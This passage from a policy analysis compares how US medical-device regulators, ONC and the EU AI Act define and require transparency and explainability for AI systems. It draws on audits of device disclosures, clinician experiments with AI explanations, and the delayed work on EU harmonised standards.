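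Generative AI makes the question harder because a chatbot can write a convincing rationale for almost any recommendation, whether or not that rationale reflects how the model produced the recommendation. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance does not address chatbots for doctors. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI during its 2027 fiscal year.

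## How did medical device regulators define the two words, and what has been disclosed?

Software that the FDA regulates as a medical device doesn't have to meet the independent review criterion, but doctors and patients still need to know what it does. Some of the advice on what to tell them comes from principles the FDA wrote with Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

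### From ten principles to two definitions

The three regulators first published ten principles for good machine learning practice in October 2021. The British edition, the MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), uses neither "transparency" nor "explainability". Principle 7 mentions "human interpretability of the model outputs", which concerns whether a doctor can make sense of a result, not whether she can follow the model. A ten-year heart attack risk of 12% is interpretable in this sense even if it comes from a neural network that nobody understands.

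Principle 9 calls for giving users information such as the device's intended use, its performance for different groups of patients, the data behind it and its known limitations. Users should also learn "the basis for decision-making when available", but the regulators did not explain what they meant by "when available".

In June 2024 the regulators published a second set of principles, this time with definitions. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* defines transparency as the degree to which "appropriate information" about a device is clearly communicated to relevant audiences. The information includes the device's intended use, development, performance "and, when available, logic". Logic means information about how the device reached an output, or the basis for a decision or action. Explainability is the degree to which someone can explain this logic in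 a way a person can understand.

These definitions make explainability one aspect of transparency, settling a relationship that the machine-learning literature had not. A developer therefore can't treat the words as synonyms or offer one in place of the other. The audience also extends beyond the health professional in the independent review criterion to include patients, carers, administrators and those who pay for treatment.

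Much remains vague, including what counts as "appropriate" information and who is a "relevant" audience. The regulators gave examples rather than limits, suggesting that users be told about patient groups that the training data represent poorly, confidence intervals for the device's outputs, and ways for a hospital to test the device on its own patients. They also advised giving people the information that suits what they are doing at the time, such as details for a hospital deciding whether to buy the device and short warnings for a doctor at a risky step.

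The principles are not compulsory. The regulators call them "considerations" and describe particular disclosures as good practice, valuable or helpful. In the FDA's statement announcing them, *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), an official said one aim was international harmonisation. A shared vocabulary may help with that even if nobody enforces it. Some medical devices have binding duties under other rules, such as the EU's AI Act.

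### What "when available" permits

Suppose two companies sell software that estimates the risk of a heart attack, one using a short points formula and the other a neural network. Both publish the software's purpose, training data and accuracy, but neither tells doctors how it arrives at a score. The first company falls short of the 2024 definition because it withholds logic it could disclose, while the second may not, because it can argue that it has no logic to disclose. The formula would be easier to understand, but it could count as less transparent even though both companies disclosed the same information.

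"Available" is also ambiguous. Logic could be unavailable because no one knows it, because the developer hasn't run a post-hoc method that might approximate it, or because it is a trade secret. The first is the most natural reading, but the regulators did not rule out the other two, which would let a developer decide how much logic is available.

Later in the same document, the FDA and its partners add another condition, saying it is valuable to provide the logic when it is "available and easily understood". A developer that knows exactly how its model works could therefore omit the logic by arguing that doctors would find it difficult. By contrast, the CFPB in 2022 and the EU's Working Party before it had refused to accept complexity as an excuse.

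There is a reasonable case for the qualifier. Without it, either an opaque device could never be fully transparent, however well tested, or developers would have an incentive to attach a plausible explanation that might be wrong. The definition of logic offers some protection against wrong explanations, because a post-hoc account that doesn't match the model is not information about how the device reached its output. But the principles don't include a test for whether an explanation matches the model.

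### The 2025 draft guidance

In January 2025, the FDA published more detailed draft guidance. The 67-page document covers devices from development to monitoring after sale, according to Al-Faruque's *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (2025). DLA Piper's *FDA issues Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions draft guidance* (2025) lists transparency among the draft's main concerns, along with bias, data quality and cybersecurity. According to another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, the FDA encourages manufacturers to provide clear labelling that explains what the AI does, its limitations and how to use it.

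The draft also contains a sample model card, a short standard summary of a model's purpose, data and performance. Developers don't have to use the format.

This advice should have more practical effect than the 2024 principles because it covers the documents developers send the FDA when they ask to sell a device. A reviewer who finds no information about the training data can ask for it. But the draft is not binding, and the final version won't be either.

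Almost two years later, the FDA has not published a final version. Taylor reported in October 2026 that the agency had made finishing it one of its top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which runs until the end of September 2027. The FDA has not committed to meeting that goal, and one of the seven final documents on the priority list was also on the previous year's list.

### A compulsory list and its removal

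Another US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), did make disclosure compulsory. ONC certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, a 2024 rule called HTI-1 required certified software that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users 31 "source attributes".

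According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a blog about medicine and AI, the list covered who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, how the developer had validated it, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach* adds that ONC wanted health providers to be able to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

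ONC avoided most of the trouble with "transparency" by listing the information to be disclosed, as French legislators had done for public algorithms. A developer might have nothing to report for some items, such as validation on outside data, but the software then had to show users that the information was missing. The 2024 principles attach no such condition to "when available", so a reader may not know whether the logic was unavailable or the developer left it out.

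The list did not include the reasons for an individual patient's score, so it required transparency but almost no explainability. It also set no minimum standard of performance, so a developer could comply with HTI-1 by accurately reporting that its tool performed poorly.

In its fact sheet on a proposed successor, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC said it planned to "fully remove" these requirements, which it called the AI model card. The law firm Reed Smith reported that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label.

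ONC released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. It had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it did eliminate the model card requirement. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reported that developers would also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the model card requirement will have been in force for just under two years.

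ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination. The first point is probably true. But Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and that some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and check software. Clinicians' neglect of the cards during care is weak evidence about whether those staff used them.

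The argument about the FDA is even weaker, because many of these tools are outside its device rules. *Nonalgorithmic* concludes that only the discrimination rule remains for such tools. That slightly overstates the gap, since developers that rely on the exclusion for clinical decision support must still meet the independent review criterion. But no one checks that they do before the software goes on sale, and the FDA loosened its advice on that criterion nine months before ONC dropped its list.

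### What the public can find out

When the FDA clears or approves a device, it normally publishes a summary that the manufacturer prepared. Researchers have used these summaries to measure how much developers disclose.

The largest of these audits, *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025), covered 1,012 devices. It scored each summary out of 17 for its information about the model, the data and the model's performance. The average was 3.3. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance. Scores rose by an average of 0.88 points after the 2021 principles. The principles may have helped, but comparing earlier and later devices can't separate their effect from other changes over the same period.

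John Lin and colleagues found similar results in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, using counts instead of a score. Of 691 devices cleared by the end of 2023, 46.7% had summaries that did not describe the study design, 53.3% omitted the training sample size and 95.5% omitted demographic information. Six devices reported data from randomised trials. A hospital with many elderly patients usually could not tell from the summary whether a developer had tested its device on elderly people.

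Disclosure does not look much better for European devices. In 2024 Jana Fehr and colleagues examined 14 radiology products with the CE mark, which manufacturers need to sell a device in the EU. The researchers used public documents to answer 55 questions about each product and converted the answers to a percentage. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%.

These audits measure only public disclosure. The FDA sees far more than the summary, and a customer may receive a manual that the researchers could not get. A device with a low score may therefore have been tested, but outsiders, including patients and rival researchers, can't check how well. The audits also show little about explainability, since a developer could score well by describing its data and accuracy without giving a reason for any single result.

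### The case against explanations

In 2021 two groups argued that regulators and hospitals should stop expecting explanations to make opaque medical AI safe. One group, Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen, wrote in *Science* that post-hoc explanations provide "ersatz understanding", because the rationale given may not be the real reason for the output. Such explanations can also be unstable, differing between two nearly identical patients. The group wanted the FDA to focus on whether devices are safe and effective, with clinical trials where appropriate.

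Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a related argument in *The Lancet Digital Health* about heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a model. A map for a suspected case of pneumonia may highlight part of a lung, but the doctor still doesn't know whether the model responded to fluid in the lung, the edge of the heart or some quirk of the image. She will tend to assume that it noticed what she would have noticed. The three writers thought that such methods could help developers find faults in a model, but they objected to using them to justify decisions about individual patients.

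Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, had agreed in 2019 that post-hoc explanations are unreliable, but concluded that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She argued that these are often about as accurate as opaque ones. Her approach works well for a risk score based on a dozen measurements, but it is harder to apply to a scan with millions of pixels, and most authorised AI devices are for radiology.

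Julia Amann and colleagues replied in 2022 that the value of an explanation depends on the setting, the user and how far developers have validated the system. They considered software that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Stig Blomberg and colleagues published a randomised trial of this software in 2021. Dispatchers who received the alerts recognised 93.1% of confirmed cardiac arrests, compared with 90.5% for those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The software alone had found more cases than dispatchers without it.

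The trial shows that an accurate model may not improve decisions if people don't act on its output. An explanation might have persuaded the dispatchers, but the trial did not test one, and dispatchers have only seconds to read an explanation.

### Experiments with clinicians

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of explanations directly in a study published in *JAMA* in December 2023. They showed 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely it was that each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Clinicians saw some cases without help and others with a model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to also see heat maps as explanations for the predictions.

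For some cases the researchers used deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. A clinician who saw a heat map highlighting something irrelevant could have known to ignore the model's advice.

| | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

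The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. Explanations reduced the harm from the biased models by about 2.3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect or made the harm slightly worse. At best, they recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy.

This is a serious problem for the theory behind the independent review criterion, which is that doctors who can see the basis for a recommendation won't rely on it too much. It doesn't refute the theory, though, because the clinicians took part through an online survey with no real patients, and a heat map is a poor way to show that a model is biased by age. A sentence giving the patient's age as the main reason might have worked better.

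In a 2024 study in *Radiology*, Drew Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an AI system, along with one of two kinds of explanation. Some physicians saw the important region of the X-ray highlighted, while others saw a similar image from an earlier case. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw highlighting were accurate 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those who saw the comparison image. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none, but neither kept most physicians from following bad advice.

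Explanations that use a specialist's own vocabulary have had mixed results. Tirtha Chanda and colleagues built a system that diagnoses melanoma and points out the visual signs dermatologists look for. In their 2024 study of 116 dermatologists, balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for melanomas and harmless moles, rose from about 66% to 72% with the AI's diagnosis alone. Adding explanations raised it only to about 73%, which was not a statistically significant gain, but it did increase the dermatologists' confidence and trust. In the group's 2025 study, with 76 dermatologists and 16 images, explanations improved balanced accuracy by a significant 2.8 percentage points over AI without them.

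A gain of that size would matter across thousands of patients, but more trust is a benefit only if the advice is trustworthy. Another 2025 experiment, in *npj Digital Medicine*, asked 63 clinicians how much blood to prepare for surgery, before and after they saw a model's advice. On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), they moved towards the advice by an average of 0.50 when shown the result alone, 0.61 with a chart of each factor's contribution and 0.73 with an explanation in clinical language added. The explanations made the advice more persuasive, but this measure does not show whether the decisions improved.

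### Can validation and disclosure replace explanation?

Validation can reveal failures that explanations of individual results would not. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis model made by Epic, a large supplier of health record software, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. In comparisons between a patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76 to 83%. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and explaining its alerts would not have helped those patients because it never issued alerts for them.

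But validation measures a model's performance over many patients, so software with an excellent record may still be wrong about the one a doctor is treating. Suppose a nurse enters a blood pressure of 210 instead of 120, and the heart-attack software returns a high score. A list of the inputs that raised the score would lead the doctor to the error. Explanations may be most useful for this kind of check, which is easier for the doctor than judging whether the model's reasoning is sound.

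Disclosure also works only if the evidence exists and reaches someone who can use it. The critics of 2021 sensibly proposed accepting less explanation in return for better proof that devices work, but the public summaries suggest that developers often do not publish that proof. Once HTI-5 takes effect, hospitals that want the 31 attributes will have to ask for them in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital system can probably insist on getting them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody to review them.

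Hospitals will also have to monitor the tools themselves. A Medicare pilot scheme, in which software helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance, gives an idea of what monitoring records can show. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the total to 84%. The public learned of problems in the scheme partly because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

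## What did the EU AI Act do with the two words?

A group advising the European Commission made explainability a part of transparency in 2019, five years before medical device regulators did. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published that April, listed transparency as one of seven requirements and divided it into traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability means keeping records of the data and steps behind a decision. Explainability covers both the technical process and the human choices around it, such as why an organisation uses the system. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with AI and what its limits are.

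The group also used a third word, "explicability", for one of the four ethical principles behind its requirements. It covered open processes, honest statements about what a system can do, and explanations of decisions "to the extent possible". The experts accepted that a model's output can't always be explained, and suggested other measures for those cases, such as traceability and auditing. A black box could therefore satisfy the principle of explicability even if its decisions couldn't be explained. They also thought people should be able to demand a suitable explanation whenever a system significantly affects their lives. Because the guidelines were voluntary, the group never had to settle what happens when someone demands an explanation of a black box's decision.

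A month later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own AI principles. One is titled "Transparency and explainability" but defines neither word. It calls for "meaningful information", a phrase also used in the GDPR, so that people understand AI in general and know when they are dealing with it. The information should also let people affected by an outcome understand it and, if it harms them, challenge it based on the factors and logic behind it. In May 2024 the OECD's members weakened the part about factors and logic, which now applies only "where feasible and useful". The AI Act, which received its final approval later that month, spreads similar aims over several articles.

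### Four versions of Article 13

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, while Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 13 requires the provider, which develops a high-risk system or puts it on the market, to make it transparent to the organisation that uses it. That organisation is the "user" in the Commission's proposal and the "deployer" in the final law. In a lending case, the user is the bank, not the loan applicant.

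| Version | What transparency must make possible |
|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Users can interpret the system's output and use it appropriately |
| Council's position, December 2022 | Users can understand the system and use it appropriately |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Providers and users can reasonably understand how the system functions, and users can explain its decisions to the people affected |
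| Final law, June 2024 | Deployers can interpret the system's output and use it appropriately |

All four versions require the system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent", but they differ over what transparency is for. Interpreting an output is the least demanding aim, since a loan officer can know what a score of 580 means without knowing how the model produced it. The Council asked for some understanding of the system itself. It also wanted the instructions to describe how users can collect, store and interpret the system's logs, which the law now requires. *Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) traces this addition to the Czech presidency's draft.

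Only Parliament defined transparency, and it did so twice. Its version of Article 13 defined transparency as using all available technical means, according to the state of the art, to make the output interpretable to the provider and the user. A new Article 4a, which set out general principles for all AI systems, defined it differently, as developing and using AI in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability", making people aware that they are dealing with AI, telling users what the AI can and cannot do, and telling affected people about their rights.

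Neither definition would have ended the argument, because the first relied on "interpretable" and the second on "explainability", and Parliament defined neither term. The definitions also conflicted. A lender's supplier that had tried every known method of making its neural network interpretable would have met the first, even if no applicant ever learned that she had any rights. Still, the first would have let a regulator check whether the provider had used the available methods.

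Parliament's version of Article 13 also connected the provider's duty to the people affected by a system's decisions. Users had to know in general how the system worked and what data it processed, so that they could explain its decisions to people who exercised a new right to an explanation. A company that sold a bank an inscrutable scoring model would probably have breached Article 13 if the bank could not explain its refusals.

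Article 4a had less force, since it asked organisations to make their best efforts and let them satisfy the principles through the Act's other requirements or through standards. Parliament's negotiators still gave the principles a prominent place. The committee report before the June vote (European Parliament, 2023) amended a recital to say that AI brings benefits "if developed in accordance with relevant general principles".

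In the deal they reached in December 2023, the institutions dropped both definitions from the articles, deleted Article 4a, and returned to the Commission's sentence almost word for word. Parliament's broader definition survives in Recital 27, with "deployers" in place of "users". There it is one of the Expert Group's seven non-binding principles, which the recital suggests using as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. Recital 72 keeps the idea that deployers should understand how a system works. In the GDPR, too, the explanation of a decision appears in a recital rather than an article.

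Parliament got one reference to explanation into the binding text. It had wanted a system's instructions to state how far the system can explain its decisions. The final version, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

Article 3 of the 2024 law defines 68 terms, but not "transparency", "explainability" or "interpret". As a result, *Article 13* on artificialintelligenceact.eu has pop-up definitions for "provider", "intended purpose" and "instructions for use" but none for "transparent".

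### What each audience gets

| Article | Who must act | Who benefits | What they should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system whose output it can interpret, with instructions |
| 14 | Provider | The people who oversee the system for the deployer | A system they can monitor, override and stop |
| 50 | Provider or deployer, depending on the case | People who encounter AI or what it produces | Notice that they are dealing with AI or artificial content |
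| 86 | Deployer | A person whom a decision harms | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements |

Article 13 requires that the deployer be able to interpret the output, but not that the model be interpretable. Interpreting an output could mean knowing what a score signifies, including the pass mark, the usual error rate and the groups for which the model is less accurate. It could also mean knowing what produced a particular score. The list of what the instructions must include favours the first, narrower meaning. It has separate items for information on interpreting the output and information on explaining it, and the drafters would hardly have needed both if interpreting already included explaining.

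Both items begin with "where applicable", which gives a provider much the same latitude as "when available" gives the developer of a medical device. A provider whose system cannot supply any information about the reasons for its output may have nothing to describe. The provider would still have to show that the system is "sufficiently transparent", but "where applicable" makes it hard to say that Article 13 always requires explainability.

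The standard for "sufficiently" transparent is also narrower than in Parliament's text. Article 13 requires enough transparency to comply with the obligations in Section 3 of the same chapter, which include following the instructions and monitoring the system. The deployer's duty to explain decisions is in a different chapter. A bank may therefore have to give its customers an explanation even though its supplier has no clear duty to make that possible, and it would be wise to ask for such a duty in the contract.

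Article 14 covers the people who oversee a system in use. They should be able to interpret its output correctly, using the available "interpretation tools and methods", and stay aware of automation bias. Under the Commission's 2021 draft, they were to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, which Gyevnar and colleagues called surely impossible for a black box. Under the final law, they should "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", as far as is appropriate and proportionate, which is achievable but vaguer. The law also does not require interpretation tools to accurately represent how the model works, so an overseer could correctly read a post-hoc explanation that is itself wrong.

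Article 50 uses "transparency" in a simpler sense, to mean telling people when they are dealing with AI or its output. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. They must also mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a way that software can detect, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. If a customer asks her bank's chatbot why she was refused a loan, Article 50 requires that she know it is a chatbot, but it doesn't give her a right to an explanation of the refusal.

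### The right in Article 86

Article 86 is the most useful provision for the refused applicant. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, she can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure, so it includes credit scoring.

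Parliament's version would have given her more. It would have entitled her to the decision's main parameters and the related input data, and it also covered harm to her "socio-economic well-being", which could include the effects of a refused loan. The phrase "main elements" is ambiguous, whereas "main parameters" was fairly clear. A bank might describe the elements of its decision by saying that the score counted for most of it and that an employee also considered her income, but she still wouldn't know how she got the score. In the Austrian phone case, the Court of Justice read the GDPR as requiring more than that.

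In another respect, Article 86 is broader than the GDPR because it applies to decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. Uber could not avoid it just by arguing that its staff had reviewed the drivers' cases. Recital 171 narrows this somewhat by referring to decisions based "mainly" on the output, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give that word.

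Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Since the Court's 2025 ruling, the GDPR has provided it for most fully automated decisions about people. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, published a commentary arguing that the new right may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR's. This seems right for fully automated refusals but too pessimistic for decisions in which an official or employee relies on a score. Such decisions are common, and the GDPR's right may not cover them.

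If a credit agency runs its own scoring system and sells the score to a bank, the agency is probably the system's deployer, but the bank takes the decision. Article 86 covers a decision "taken by the deployer", so neither company clearly has to explain the decision to the applicant. The Court closed a similar gap in the GDPR by treating SCHUFA's score as a decision, and it could do the same here. Until then, the applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR.

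The European consumer organisation BEUC, which had campaigned for the right to explanation, argues in its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let consumers challenge a decision effectively. Recital 171 supports this, since it calls for an explanation that people can use to exercise their rights. But an explanation of the system's "role" would often be too general for that purpose, which the article itself does not state.

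### Two critiques of the draft

Gyevnar and colleagues, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at Edinburgh, compared the Commission's draft with research on explainable AI. They argue that researchers in that field mostly treat transparency as a property of an algorithm in isolation. In law, transparency is a relation between a system and its developers, users and wider society, and a means to other ends, such as finding out who is to blame when a system fails. Computer scientists who read the draft as engineering instructions therefore found it infeasible or excessive. Lawyers who equate legal transparency with an explanation tool make the opposite mistake and do not address the wider harms of secrecy.

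They do not think better-informed legislators could have removed the mismatch, because the law has to adapt technical ideas to legal purposes, but they still ask for the terms to be "better defined and scoped". These positions are compatible because a court can give "transparent" its own legal meaning, but to find out whether a given system meets it, the court needs engineers who understand the question.

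Gyevnar and colleagues' practical examples are more useful than the general contrast. Suppose a bank's supplier adds a separate program that generates reasons for each score. That program may count as an AI system under the Act, and it is unclear whether it needs its own assessment. Gyevnar and colleagues would assess the two together, since an explanation program only makes sense alongside the model it explains. They also ask whether a supplier that improves the explanations must have the whole system certified again, which would give the supplier a reason to keep the old ones. The Act does not directly settle this, although an assessor would have to ask whether the new program is a "substantial modification".

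They also complained that the draft never defined "output". An engineer may count a model's internal weights as outputs, along with its final score, and a duty to explain the weights could expose trade secrets. The final law replaced the draft's list of AI techniques with a definition of AI closer to the OECD's, which they had mentioned as an alternative. The law still gives only examples of outputs, such as predictions and recommendations. These suggest that "output" means the final score, which probably resolves the ambiguity in most cases.

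Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) made a more basic objection in *Reclaiming transparency*. They argued that transparency originally meant outsiders could see for themselves, and that AI policy has replaced this with explanation. The organisation under scrutiny then chooses what to reveal and how to describe it, and outsiders cannot check whether the account is true. Once an explanation seems to be enough, no one needs to open the black box, and keeping it closed starts to look legitimate.

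Their main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax authority algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Families went bankrupt and authorities took thousands of children into care. When victims challenged the decisions, officials told them they could not see the algorithm's inputs, and some reportedly justified a decision "because the algorithm said so". A fluent explanation from the same authority might have made the problem harder to expose. The contradictory account that CK received in the Austrian phone case also supports this argument.

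Busuioc and colleagues concede that raw documents are harder to understand than a prepared explanation, and that publishing them does not make anyone act on them. They answer that citizens need not read everything themselves, since journalists, researchers and campaign groups can do it for them. La Quadrature du Net did this with the source code of the French benefits agency. This answer is less convincing for a neural network, because an outsider with all the weights may learn little without the training data and the time to test the model. The best reading of their argument is that explanations should be kept, but should come with access for someone who can check them.

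The Act provides some of that access, mostly to officials. Providers must document a system's general logic and key design choices, and supervisors can demand the documentation but must keep confidential information secret. The public gets a database of registered systems, part of which the EU made less informative in the summer of 2026. A provider can decide that its system falls under Annex III but is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk. It must still register the system, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) removed the requirement to include a short summary of the grounds for that decision. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but outsiders will not see the summary that would have let them question the decision.

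### Who decides what is "sufficiently transparent"

Courts will ultimately decide what Article 13 requires, as they did with the GDPR, but most providers first assess their own systems. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors. The developer of a credit-scoring model therefore decides for itself whether the model is transparent enough, records its reasons and declares that it complies, though a supervisor may later disagree.

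Harmonised standards are meant to reduce this guesswork. The Commission asks two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for the Act's requirements. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply. Following a standard is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains that providers may interpret the law themselves. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that providers who do so bear the risk of getting it wrong. A small company with no lawyers specialising in AI will probably prefer the standard.

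Gyevnar and colleagues doubted that standards bodies should have so much influence over a word connected with fundamental rights. They thought the bodies lacked the necessary expertise and remit, and that industry's influence would tend to make them favour paperwork showing compliance over information that helps a system's users. They preferred the British plan to rely on sector regulators, who know what transparency has to achieve in, say, medicine or finance. The FDA's four versions of one phrase suggest that a specialist regulator can find this difficult too.

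International standards bodies had defined both words before the Act existed. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 vocabulary of AI terms, defines explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. It adds that this answers the question "why?" without arguing that the result was the best one. It defines transparency separately for organisations and systems. A transparent organisation communicates its activities and decisions, while a transparent system is one about which appropriate information is available to the relevant people. The definition for systems is nearly as open to interpretation as Article 13, since someone still has to decide what information is appropriate.

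A newer standard, ISO/IEC 12792, classifies the information that can be disclosed about AI systems and describes its relevance to different audiences. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) dates the European edition to November 2025. The taxonomy can help a provider and a deployer discover that they mean different things by "transparency", but it does not specify how much information is sufficient under Article 13. Adopting an international standard in Europe also does not by itself create a presumption of compliance.

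The Commission can also publish guidelines, and the Act requires them for the high-risk requirements, including Article 13. The 2026 amendments extended this requirement to the deployer's duties. By July 2026 the Commission had finished its guidelines on Article 50, whose duties include telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, and had drafted some on which systems count as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Forum's account of the guidance so far includes none on the meaning of Article 13.

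The standards committee's work is hard for outsiders to follow. An expert who built a public tracker wrote on the AI Standards Hub that a clear picture had required "insider access to committee meetings" or piecing together fragments of minutes. In 2026, after an inquiry into a complaint, the European Ombudsman told the Commission's president that important issues about the transparency of the process remained. Reading the results can also mean paying for them, as Germany's standards body sells the draft on human oversight from €105.20. The Court of Justice ruled in a toy safety case in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, but the ruling has not made drafts free.

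### The unfinished transparency standard

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards in ten areas, including transparency and information for users, by the end of April 2025. In May 2025 Bertuzzi reported in *EU's AI Act standards to be ready* that most would arrive shortly after the high-risk duties took effect in August 2026. At a committee meeting in Copenhagen that November, the Commission urged delegates to deliver the "long-overdue" standards, according to a trade union account on CEN-CENELEC's page *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

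By then the two bodies had agreed to speed up their work. They normally put a draft out for comment, revise it and hold a formal vote. Under an exceptional measure of October 2025, they can skip the vote if the first round goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that they will then hold comments from that round for the next version. If someone objects that a draft requires too little of providers, it could become the official route to compliance before anyone deals with the objection.

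CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard to appear, EN 18286 on quality management, in July. It covers how a provider organises its work, including documentation, and supports Article 17. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the standard took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published the decision citing it. Providers now have a recognised standard for their procedures but not for the transparency of their products.

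The transparency standard has a more confused history. It belongs to the EN 18229 series, and an early draft of Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to the catalogue of the Institute for Standardization of Serbia. In March 2026 the institute's entry for *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) listed transparency in Part 3, with human oversight. By May, Part 1 covered only logging, as the draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows. In August the German standards body DIN published a draft of Part 3, which DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists as covering only human oversight.

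Transparency now seems to be in Part 2. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from an EU-funded standards project, titles that part "Transparency". DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* has the same summary but a different title, "Accuracy and robustness", which is presumably left over from an earlier plan. DIN dates its draft edition January 2027.

In December 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force, providers have no finished European standard on transparency. The quality management standard took about a year to get from public comment to citation in the Official Journal. If the transparency standard takes as long, it will be cited roughly at the end of 2027. That would leave providers little or no time to apply it before the new deadline.

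### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

That deadline comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act that is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2026. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply, and delayed the duties without changing the wording of Article 13. The duties for the uses in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in the products covered by Annex I moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

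In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council of the EU gave as their reasons the late arrival of standards and other guidance, and the late creation of national authorities. The lack of authorities would have been a serious problem even if the standards had been finished. The Future of Privacy Forum found that, at the time of its review, only a few countries, including Italy, Ireland and Latvia, had notified the Commission of the contact points that the Act requires.

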